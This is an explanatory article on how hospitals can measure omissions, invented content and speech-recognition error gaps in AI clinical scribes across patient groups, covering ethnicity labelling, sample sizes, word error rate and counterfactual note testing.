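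Omissions deserve particular attention because they are common and a clinician can't see them on the page. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences from one scribe that found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, five products omitted or misrecorded an average of 26.3% of key clinical elements, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The same notes averaged 36 out of 45 on a general quality scale, so a hospital that looked only at that score could easily miss how much information was left out.

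Testers should avoid reporting omissions as a share of all errors. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found that omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other audits. Much of that difference may come from dividing by the total number of errors. In the same audit, 15.4% of notes contained an omission, close to the 18% in the one other study that reported a share of notes. If testers used shares of errors to compare groups, a group whose notes had a lot of invented content could appear to have few omissions.

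The list of relevant facts should come from the recording, because doctors' notes are incomplete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts and found 7 to 11 discrepancies in each. If doctors tend to leave out more of what some patients say, a scribe that does the same would look accurate when compared with the doctors' notes. The paper also recommends reporting the checking method's false alarm rate, because a method that flags everything will catch every omission.

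Counting serious errors separately prevents a misspelt street name from weighing as much as a missing penicillin allergy. In *One note in three*, 31.3% of notes contained at least one verified failure. The failures were concentrated in allergies and medicines, invented details about who the patient was, and physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultation was by telephone. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* counted errors by type and scored their severity separately. Clinicians should define a serious error before they know which group each note comes from.

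Correction time shows how much extra work a scribe creates, but hurried doctors may sign faulty drafts quickly. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) avoided this problem by having clinicians listen to 57 mock consultations and then correct the notes in software that timed them. The clinicians also marked which errors were critical. One of the five notes for each consultation was the doctor's own, so the models could be compared with a human.

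*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* asked doctors whether each draft note contained biased language. This question can catch an obvious insult, but testers also need to count milder wording, such as "claims", across all the notes for each group of patients.

### Averages and the worst-served group

An average over all patients mostly reflects the largest group. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an automated scribe's notes were about as good as human scribes' for adults but worse for children. A hospital that treats mainly adults might miss this difference if it looked only at the overall score.

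An average can improve while the service gets worse for some patients. Suppose a scribe omits 3% of relevant facts for 900 English speakers and 12% for 100 patients with interpreters, and that every patient states the same number of relevant facts. The overall omission rate is 3.9%. An update then lowers the rate to 2% for English speakers but raises it to 15% for patients with interpreters. The overall rate falls to 3.3%, so the supplier could truthfully advertise the product as more accurate.

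The average error rate is useful for estimating the total number of errors. A hospital deciding whether a scribe is safe for all its patients should also report the error rate for the worst-served group. It needs the rates for the other groups too, because the gap between groups can close when the scribe gets worse for the patients it used to serve well.

The highest error rate among many small groups may be partly due to chance. Suppose a hospital divides 600 notes into 20 groups of 30, and each note has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, regardless of group. There is about a 40% chance that at least one group will have seven or more faulty notes, which would make its error rate look more than twice as high as it really is.

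## Identifying the groups and collecting enough cases

A hospital can compare its scribe's omissions between groups only if it knows which group each patient belongs to and has enough consultations from each group. Hospital records often give the wrong ethnicity and rarely describe a patient's accent. Even a hospital with thousands of consultations a year may have only a few dozen in Somali.

### Patients' answers and hospital records

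The best way to learn a patient's ethnicity or first language is usually to ask. No laboratory test can determine ethnicity, so researchers generally check other sources against people's own answers. Asking separately whether a patient wants an interpreter also helps, because some patients chat easily in English but need Spanish to describe a pain.

Most records have a field for race or ethnicity, but staff may have filled it in without asking. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) asked 4,333 parents in Michigan to choose their child's race or ethnicity from the same list of options that the child's record used. The record matched the parent's answer exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. Merging the options into five or six broad groups raised the match to between 79% and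 88%. At least 97% of the children recorded as Black were also Black according to their parents, but only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents described them as Black were recorded that way.

Accuracy also depends on the group. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) compared English health records with the same people's answers in the 2021 census. Agreement was at least 96% for White British and 93% for Bangladeshi people, but no higher than 19% for "Other Black" and 6% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller people. A hospital could use such records to compare White British and Bangladeshi patients, but they would be nearly useless for Gypsy or Irish Traveller patients. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that accuracy varied widely between hospitals in Florida,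 so each hospital should check its own records by asking a sample of patients.

Records rarely include income, so researchers often use the average for the patient's neighbourhood. For example, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used the median household income of small census areas. This method treats a cleaner who rents a room in a wealthy district as wealthy. A hospital can measure financial hardship more directly by asking patients whether they have trouble paying for medicines.

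### Guessing ethnicity from a surname and address

In the maternity study, only 19% of the insurer's members had stated their race or ethnicity, so the researchers relied on guesses for the rest. US organisations often make such guesses with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, tested on 1.9 million members of a health plan. The guesses had a correlation of 0.76 with people's own answers. The method has four steps:

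1. Use census tables to find what share of people with the patient's surname belong to each group.
2. Find what share of each group's national population lives in her neighbourhood.
3. Multiply the two shares for each group.
4. Divide each result by the total for all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For group *r*, surname *s* and area *g*, this gives:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

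The symbol Σ means a sum over all the groups, with *r′* standing for each group in turn.

Suppose 60% of people with a patient's surname are White and 40% are Black, and her neighbourhood is home to 0.01% of the country's White population and 0.04% of its Black population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for White and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 for Black, so the probability that she is Black is 0.016 ÷ (0.006 + 0.016) = 73%. If she moved to an area with 0.04% of the White population and 0.005% of the Black population, the probability would fall to 8%.

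Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, compared guesses of voters' race with the race the voters had stated when they registered. They used a version of BISG that also accounts for party registration, and gave each voter the most probable label. The table shows the share of each group that received a wrong label.

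| Voters | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Everyone | 15.1% | 15.4% |

In the wealthiest neighbourhoods, nearly all Black voters received the wrong race label. Many Black and White Americans share surnames, so a guess at race from surname and address depends mostly on the address. A hospital that used these labels to check a scribe would leave many of its better-off Black patients out of the Black group.

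### How wrong labels change a gap

Wrong labels mix the groups together, which tends to make a gap look smaller. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, give a formula for two groups in the same area:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of patients labelled Black who are not Black, and *b* is the share of patients labelled White who are Black. The formula assumes that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area.

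*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) gives counts for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, labelled with a version of BISG that also uses first names. Among Black and White voters only, *a* is about 23% and *b* is about 11%. If a scribe omitted 15% of relevant facts for Black patients and 10% for White patients, labels with these error rates would shrink the measured gap from 5 percentage points to 3.3.

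Guessed labels can also exaggerate a gap when their errors are related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues studied car insurance premiums, which vary by postcode. Mixing the groups would by itself have made the gap between Black and White drivers 36% smaller. Instead, the gap was 29% larger with guessed labels than with people's own answers, because the label errors also varied by postcode.

Errors in recorded ethnicity can have similar effects. *Quality of ethnicity data within Scottish health records and implications of misclassification* (Amele, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) compared the risk of severe COVID-19 in other ethnic groups with the risk in the White Scottish majority. For Gypsy/Traveller people, the risk was 1.68 times as high when ethnicity was taken from census answers, but 0.73 times as high when it was taken from health records. For people recorded as Caribbean or Black, the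 ratio was 1.05 with census answers and 1.86 with health records. The figure of 0.73 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 5.15), so the health records don't show that Gypsy/Traveller people were at lower risk.

Using the probabilities instead of the most likely label avoids some errors. A patient with a 73% probability of being Black then counts as 0.73 of a Black patient and 0.27 of a White one. But this can still understate a gap. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) studied the gap in Democratic Party registration between Black and White voters, which was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG method gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and their corrected method gave 48.5.

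The correction assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. This assumption could fail for a scribe if testers count misspelt names as errors. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared several methods on 267,212 business loans and found that none was best for every purpose, and that some reversed the direction of a gap. BISG can help a hospital search thousands of old notes for possible gaps, but in a planned test with a few hundred patients, it is a poor substitute for asking them their race.

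### Broad categories and accents

Even a correct label can be too broad. The US government's standard, described in OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, has seven minimum categories, including "Asian", which covers both a Vietnamese-speaking grandmother and an engineer who grew up speaking English in California. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that McCartan's correction worked less well for Asian borrowers, which they attribute to differences between people from different countries.

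"Non-native speaker" is even less informative for a test of speech recognition. If a scribe omits 6% of facts for German speakers and 18% for Vietnamese speakers, the overall rate in a test with equal numbers of each will be 12%, which is not accurate for either group. It is better to record each patient's first language and combine languages later if necessary.

Accent and dialect need their own labels. Not all Black Americans speak African American English, and many who do will switch out of it when talking to a doctor. Testers can ask patients where they grew up and which languages they spoke at home. They can also have two people who know the dialect independently mark its features in each recording, without seeing the scribe's note. If the listeners often disagree, the label is too unreliable to use.

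### Consent and the choice of recordings

Patients should know why the hospital wants this information and that refusing won't affect their care. A guess about ethnicity is sensitive too, especially if the patient has declined to answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes how LinkedIn compares its systems' performance across racial groups using BISG probabilities, without assigning each member to a single category. A hospital can store the labels separately from the recordings and publish only group totals, within the legal limits on using sensitive data. Small totals can still identify someone, so Razieh and colleagues withheld every count below 10.

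A patient who agrees to a scribe hasn't necessarily agreed to let testers listen to the recording. The hospital should ask for that permission separately, in the patient's own language, and count the refusals in each group, since refusals can skew the sample.

Real recordings include the interruptions, background noise and half-finished sentences that a scribe has to handle. But no two patients say the same things, so a gap in accuracy between groups may come from what they said. Actors can read the same script in different accents without exposing anyone's medical history. They should use their own accents, since an imitation may contain only the most obvious features. Synthetic voices are cheaper and can repeat a script exactly, but software trained on few speakers of a dialect may reproduce it badly. A sensible order is to use synthetic voices to look for possible problems, actors to test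 them under controlled conditions, and real recordings to see whether they occur in the clinic.

### How many consultations a test needs

The number of cases depends on the size of the gap the hospital wants to detect. Suppose a scribe omits 10% of relevant facts for one group and 15% for another. Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If each fact were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

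*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% threshold and 80% power, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the omission rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 facts per group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can do this kind of calculation.

Facts from the same consultation aren't independent. If the patient speaks softly or the microphone is under a coat, the scribe may miss several of them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the number of cases by:

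*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of facts per consultation and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between facts from the same consultation. When *ρ* is 0, facts from one consultation are no more alike than facts from different ones, and when it is 1, the scribe gets all the facts in a consultation right or all of them wrong. With ten facts per consultation and a correlation of 0.1, *D* is 1.9, so the test needs about 1,300 facts from 130 consultations in each group. In practice, most correlations lie between 0 and 0.20.

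| Correlation | *D* | Consultations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 99 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 130 |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 191 |

A small pilot can show which row to use. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* rearranges the formula as *ρ* = (*D* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1). If the variance of the omission rate in the pilot is 1.6 times what it would be if the facts were independent, *D* is 1.6 and the correlation is 0.6 ÷ 9, or about 0.07.

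Checking more facts in each consultation helps only a little. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the facts from 10 to 20 lowers the number of consultations needed from 130 to 99, and checking even more facts can't lower it below about 68. Ignoring the correlation can make a result look far more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was three times the uncorrected one.

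The same problem arises when one actor reads many scripts. A hundred recordings of one Nigerian speaker mainly show how the scribe handles her voice. Some published speech studies also have few speakers. Wrong group labels also increase the number of consultations needed. With the North Carolina error rates, the 5-point gap would look like 3.3 points, and the test would need about 290 consultations per group instead of 130.

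Serious errors need larger samples because they are rarer and each note counts only once. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 notes per group.

### When a group is small

In the earlier example of 1,000 notes, 20 were about Spanish speakers over 75. At that rate, a random sample would need 6,500 notes to include 130 of these patients. With 20 consultations in each group and the same assumptions as before, the test would have 80% power only if the scribe omitted about 24% of facts for one group and 10% for the other.

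Adding English-speaking patients is easy but has limited value. Even with an unlimited number of them, the test would need about 76 consultations from the smaller group to detect a difference between 10% and 15%.

Common formulas for the margin of error are also unreliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual method with fewer than a few hundred data points. If 20 notes contain no serious errors, that method gives a margin of error of zero, but a scribe that makes serious errors in 14% of notes would still produce 20 notes without any about 5% of the time.

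The most direct way to get enough cases from a small group is targeted recruitment. A hospital can invite every patient who needs a Somali interpreter until it has enough recordings, while sampling only some of its English speakers. When it calculates an overall error rate, it has to weight each group by its share of the hospital's patients, or the Somali speakers will count for too much.

Hospitals can also pool their results. Six hospitals with 22 Somali consultations each would have 132 in total. They need to use the same version of the scribe, define an omission in the same way and compare groups within each hospital before combining the results. Otherwise, if a noisy clinic treats most of the Somali patients, omissions caused by the noise could be mistaken for a language gap.

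Statistical models can use data from similar groups to estimate results for a group with few cases. Suppose the scribe omits 25% of facts in 20 Somali consultations, while the average for all interpreted consultations is 14%. A model that gave the two figures equal weight would estimate 19.5% for Somali. With more Somali recordings, the model would give the Somali figure more weight. Such estimates are usually more stable, but they can hide a real problem if the scribe handles Somali much worse than other languages. A report should therefore show the original result and the number of consultations next to the estimate.

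Some groups may still have too few cases to compare. A hospital with 12 consultations in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, should report that it can't tell whether the scribe works as well in Tigrinya as in English, rather than that it found no gap. Those 12 recordings are still worth checking by hand, because a doctor who finds that the scribe has changed "no allergies" to "allergies" can act on the error without knowing how often it happens. Until the hospital has more evidence, it can have clinicians write these notes themselves or check each draft with the interpreter before the patient leaves.

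## Testing speech recognition

A hospital can usually test a scribe's transcripts separately from its notes. A tester records consultations, has people transcribe them, lines up each human transcript with the automatic one, counts the differences and compares the results between groups. A mistake at any of these steps can create a false gap or hide a real one.

### From a recording to an error rate

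The recordings should contain natural speech. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented varieties of American English. Many described pronouncing words with exaggerated care, or switching out of their dialect, to make voice technology work. Patients who read sentences aloud to a laptop may do the same, and the test will then miss errors that occur when they talk to a doctor.

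Mistakes in the human transcript also distort the result. If a transcriber doesn't know a patient's dialect and writes the wrong word, a speech recognition system that got the word right is marked wrong. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded nurses' visits to patients at home in New York and found that outside transcription services made about 14 errors per 100 words. The researchers instead had two assistants with experience of home care write down every word, including "um" and repetitions. A third person checked a random 30% of the transcripts. Correcting an automatic draft is quicker than typing from scratch, but a listener who reads "fifteen" may not notice that the patient said "fifty". Transcribers should therefore work without seeing the output of the system under test.

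The tester also needs spelling rules, so that "five hundred" and "500" count as a match. Some rules affect one group more than another. For example, an archive of African American speech uses the standard spelling "test" even when the speaker says "tes". Software that writes "tes" has recorded the sound accurately, but the comparison counts it as an error.

Alignment software then pairs the words in the two transcripts in the way that needs the fewest changes. In this example, the patient spoke eight words:

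| Human transcript | I | stopped | taking | the | white | tablets | on | – | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcript | I | started | taking | the | – | tablets | on | a | Monday |

The automatic transcript substitutes "started" for "stopped", leaves out "white" and adds "a". Word error rate is:

word error rate = (substituted words + omitted words + added words) ÷ words spoken

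Here it is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100%, because software can add more words than the patient spoke.

How a tester combines the error rates of separate sentences can greatly change the result. Suppose the software misses a patient's one-word answer, "No", and makes one mistake in her next sentence of 19 words. The average of the two error rates is 53%, but only two of the 20 words, or 10%, are wrong. In the home-care study, Amazon's general speech recognition had an average error rate of 86% for utterances (stretches of speech by one person) of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than 11. Zolnoori and colleagues attribute the high rate for short utterances mainly to software assigning the patient's words to the nurse.

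If patients in one group give shorter answers, averaging the error rates of separate sentences could exaggerate the gap between groups. It is safer to divide each patient's total errors by her total words, then average the results within each group. Errors in short answers are also worth counting separately, because "no" may be the reply to a question about allergies.

To estimate the uncertainty in the gap, the tester can have a computer repeatedly draw a random sample of patients from each group, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, and recalculate the gap each time. Each sample should include all the sentences from every patient drawn. The middle 95% of the results give a range for the gap.

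### What word error rate misses

Suppose a patient says "I do not have chest pain today" and the transcript leaves out "not". One of the seven words is missing, so the word error rate is 14%. The rate is the same if another patient says "Um, I have been sleeping quite well" and the transcript leaves out "um". After the first error, the transcript lists a symptom that the patient denied, while the second error makes no difference to the patient's care.

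In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to rate how much the errors in 298 short transcripts would change their understanding of the patient's condition. The transcripts came from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and from mock GP consultations. The clinicians judged most errors harmless, and word error rate was only weakly related to their ratings. They initially agreed on 79% of the transcripts, so a hospital should have at least two clinicians rate errors and discuss any disagreements.

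One way to focus on important words is to count errors on a fixed list of medical terms. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) compiled a list of 19,373 names of drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Only 2.7% of the words in a set of mock consultations were on the list, so missing every one would add just 2.7 percentage points to the software's overall error rate. A multi-word name counts as one term, so if the patient says "insulin glargine" and the software writes "insulin lispro", it gets no credit for "insulin".

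Overall word error rate and the error rate on medical terms can rank systems very differently. On the doctors' speech in the mock consultations, MedASR, a model designed for medical dictation, had an overall word error rate of 42.8%, compared with 19.1% for a small version of OpenAI's Whisper. Their error rates on medical terms were 24.5% and 23.4%, too close to tell apart.

Behling's list relies on Canadian drug names and lacks most laboratory terms. Since "not" isn't a medical term, the count would also miss the error about chest pain. A clinician can fill these gaps by marking the important items in each human transcript before seeing the automatic one. These should include drug names, doses, allergies, symptoms, dates and words such as "no" and "not". The tester then reports the share of these items that the software got wrong for each group, alongside the word error rate.

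Errors with "no" and "not" are common enough to count separately. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, ran Whisper on 272 mock consultations and checked whether any relevant finding changed from absent to present in the transcript, or the reverse. This happened at least once in 19% of consultations with clean audio, and in 35% with background speech added at the lowest volume tested. Noisy clinics could therefore have more of these errors. A separate test is needed to check whether the errors reach the note.

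### Evidence on race and accent

The best-known comparison of Black and White speakers dates from 2020, when Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the study's average word error rates as 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) points out that the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. Since the words were the same, this suggests that the software had trouble with the sound of the speech. Suppliers have updated their products many times since 2020, so the study can't show how large the gap is now.

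Scott and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM in 2022. The average error rate was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for White speakers, and IBM's product had the same rate for both. But the speakers read lists of words aloud, which is not much like talking in a consultation, and there were only four speakers in each ethnic group.

Zolnoori and colleagues recorded real patients, so their study provides some of the most relevant evidence for scribes. They tested four systems but excluded one, Meta's wav2vec 2.0, from the comparison because its transcripts were very poor. The table gives the median word error rate for the other three.

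| System | White patients | Black patients | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general system | 33% | 50% | 17 |
| Amazon's medical system | 37% | 54% | 17 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 72% | 75% | 3 |

The gaps for Amazon's systems were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.0012. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the groups did not really differ. But the 860 utterances came from only five Black and five White patients, and the calculation appears to treat every utterance as independent.

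With 86 utterances per patient and a correlation of 0.05 between utterances from the same patient, the clustering correction is *D* = 1 + 85 × 0.05 = 5.25. The 860 utterances then carry about as much information as 164 independent ones. This raises the p-values to roughly 0.29 and 0.16, so neither gap would be significant. The gap for the medical system would stay significant only if the correlation were below about 0.02.

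The difference between the two groups of five people was large and in the same direction as Koenecke's result. This is a good reason to test more patients, but such a small sample can't show how large the gap is for home-care patients in general. The researchers had also picked ten of the longest recordings with little background noise. Errors in medical names such as "Tylenol" were more common for White patients, but only 21 such names came up. Whisper's small gap isn't reassuring, because its error rate was above 70% for both groups.

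Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether gaps in error rates between accents shrink as the technology improves. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including versions of Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, on eight datasets of English speech. In each dataset, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English.

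The gap shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. In L2-Arctic, which mainly contains recordings of people who speak English as a second language, even the system that did best with Vietnamese-accented speech had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR-83, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap narrowed overall but grew again with the most recent releases. The newest system, from November 2025, had a gap of about 9 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

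The gaps on the other six datasets may also have changed. With only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the analysis could miss a slow improvement. The systems also came from different companies with different aims. In the most extreme case, the error rate for one accent was 65 points higher for Meta's MMS than for the system released before it, a version of Whisper. Meta had designed MMS to cover many more languages, and a customer who stayed with Whisper wouldn't have seen that jump. Still, a buyer can't assume that a newer system will have a smaller gap.

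### Choosing a benchmark

Developers' choice of benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare systems, may help explain why these gaps last. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' own reports, and only 12 considered accent at all. Mainstream US English was always included. A developer would therefore notice if a new version became worse at mainstream US English, but might not notice the same problem with Vietnamese-accented English.

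A single benchmark score can also mislead readers about how well a system will work in a clinic. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen has an error rate of about 5% on a popular leaderboard, but nearly double that for speakers with Cantonese accents or accents influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language. Some recent systems had gaps of about 10 points on simple sentences read aloud and about 20 points on unscripted speech.

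A hospital that receives an error rate from a supplier should ask who spoke in the test recordings, whether they were reading aloud, and how many speakers each group contained. A benchmark of real or acted consultations is more relevant than one of audiobooks, but it still needs separate results for each accent.

### How features of a dialect cause errors

Mojarad and Tang studied how two regular features of African American English affect speech recognition. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and shorten the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". They ran five systems on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers.

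Error rates were 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher when the speaker left out "is" or "are". Shortening a word's ending mainly affected the transcription of that word. The odds of a correct transcription were 1.23 to 2.16 times as high, depending on the system, when the speaker pronounced the full ending. Shortened endings added at most 3.2 percentage points to the error rate for the whole utterance, and most of the systems showed no clear increase when the analysis counted each utterance only once.

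Speech recognition systems often use neighbouring words as clues, so one error could make the next more likely. Mojarad and Tang therefore checked whether the two features together raised the error rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. They found no sign of this. For example, if a missing "is" adds 10 points to the error rate and a shortened ending adds two, an utterance with both would have an error rate about 12 points higher. But the estimates are imprecise, and the combined effect could be anywhere from eight points smaller than the sum to four points larger.

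Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink. The larger version of wav2vec 2.0 had an overall error rate of 42.1%, compared with 47.9% for the smaller one. A missing "is" or "are" added 13.0 points to the larger model's error rate and 11.1 points to the smaller one's. Results were similar for two versions of Kaldi, an older type of system, one trained on ten times as much data as the other. The researchers tested only the smallest version of Whisper, so they can't show whether its larger versions have the same problem.

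The study compared different sentences, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gaps. The software that identified shortened endings was also unreliable. Its labels matched one human annotator's 64% of the time and the other's 41% of the time, and these errors could make the effect of the endings look smaller than it is.

Word error rate may overstate the harm when a patient leaves out "is". If a patient says "she happy" and the software writes "she is happy", the error rate is 50%, although the meaning is the same. But leaving out "is" or "are" also made the software more likely to get another word in the utterance wrong. A tester can find out whether these errors matter by checking how often they affect the items that clinicians marked as important.

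Vowel pronunciation can also cause errors. Scott and colleagues describe speakers who pronounce "pen" like "pin", which could cause an error when a patient mentions an insulin pen. Knowing which feature of speech causes an error helps a supplier more than knowing only the patient's race, because the supplier can look for training recordings with that feature.

### Older voices

The evidence on age is weaker. Tam and Chen found more transcription errors for synthetic voices made to sound older, but these may not sound much like a real patient of 80. Participants in the home-care study averaged 68 years old and the error rates were high, but the study had no younger group for comparison.

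Mojarad and Tang found that the youngest speakers generally had higher error rates than older ones. But the age bands differed between cities and recording conditions varied, so the researchers advise against attributing the difference to age. Recordings of actors of different ages reading the same script would provide clearer evidence.

### Speech impairment and invented text

Some speech recognition systems produce text when nobody is speaking. This is a particular risk for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from an archive of people with aphasia and a comparison group. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and these errors were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

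The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, including some that described violence or made false claims about people. In one example from Koenecke (2024), the speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people".

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that Whisper's text generator works much like a language model. When the audio provides little information, it tends to continue with fluent text. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 clips that contained only background room noise. People still download this older model about 4.6 million times a month.

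Training can reduce the problem, though a crude fix may harm other patients. A version of Whisper adapted for Malay, whose training included audio without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it deleted the speech from 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, which could be a serious problem for people who stammer. When Zolkepli trained Whisper on silent clips and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, the best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips. It also became better at recognising those phrases when they were actually spoken. Another modified version, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), produced no harmful invented text on the aphasia recordings, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

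Invented text can have little effect on the overall word error rate. Twelve invented words in a consultation of 1,200 words add only one percentage point, even if they describe a suicide attempt. The test recordings should keep their natural pauses, including the silence while a doctor listens to a patient's chest, so that a tester can search the transcript for text at moments when nobody was speaking. The tester can then report the number of invented passages per consultation for each group.

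Patients with the condition can help plan the test. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) call for audits that involve the affected community, using aphasia as their example. People with aphasia might point out, for instance, that a repeated word is sometimes a correction, so deleting the second attempt changes their meaning.

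### Are these the systems that scribes use?

The published evidence doesn't show which speech recognition system most current scribes use. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) reviews 19 health-care studies that combined speech recognition with language models. About half used Whisper, but research projects may prefer it because it is free to download, so its share among commercial scribes could be quite different. The studies rarely tested for differences between groups.

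There is some evidence that similar systems have reached patients. Koenecke (2025) summarizes the Whisper research and cites an Associated Press report about a hospital transcription tool that invented text. Ellis and colleagues took their cataract calls from a live telephone service and transcribed them with Google's Chirp. Neither example shows how often scribes make these errors.

Even a scribe that uses Whisper or an Amazon system may perform differently from how those systems did in published tests, because the supplier may have trained the system further or added a list of drug names. A hospital considering a scribe should ask which system and version it uses, and request the unedited transcripts of the hospital's own test recordings. If the supplier won't provide the transcripts, or the scribe writes notes directly from the audio, the hospital can't calculate a word error rate and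 will have to compare the finished notes with the recordings.

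## Testing the written note by changing only the patient

Even with an accurate transcript, a scribe's language model may write about some patients differently from others. A counterfactual test can reveal this by giving the model two typed transcripts that are identical except for the words that identify the patient's group. Because the transcripts are typed, speech recognition can't cause a difference between the notes.

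### How to run the test

The tester needs a way to put a typed transcript into the scribe, and not every product has one. In *One note in three*, one of the three scribes took its input through a software interface, while the other two had to listen to replayed audio. If a product accepts only audio, the hospital can ask the supplier to run the transcripts through the same model with the same instructions. The test then has seven steps:

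1. Choose transcripts that make medical sense for every group in the test.
2. Remove clues to the patient's identity, such as names, titles and pronouns.
3. Insert one group marker at a time, such as "Mr" or "Mrs" with matching pronouns.
4. Make a control version by rewording something unrelated to the patient's group.
5. Generate several notes from each version, each in a new session.
6. Compare the omissions, invented content and wording.
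7. Have clinicians check the differences by hand, without knowing which version each note came from.

Changing only the patient takes care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) had a language model swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male" and words such as "mother" and "father", and keep everything else the same. In the consultation about dizziness, a swap like this could also turn the patient's daughter, who is interpreting, into a son. A difference between the notes might then come from the interpreter's gender, so the tester should leave relatives unchanged.

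The effect of the name itself needs a separate check. The main test in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changed the patient's gender and first name together, but the researchers also ran versions that changed only one of the two. Replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", both Black women's names, shows how much a new name alters the answer when the group stays the same.

A version with no group marker is a useful addition, but the model may not treat it as neutral. In *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, small models mostly assumed the patient was male when a short dialogue didn't reveal the gender. The main comparison should therefore be between the woman's notes and the man's.

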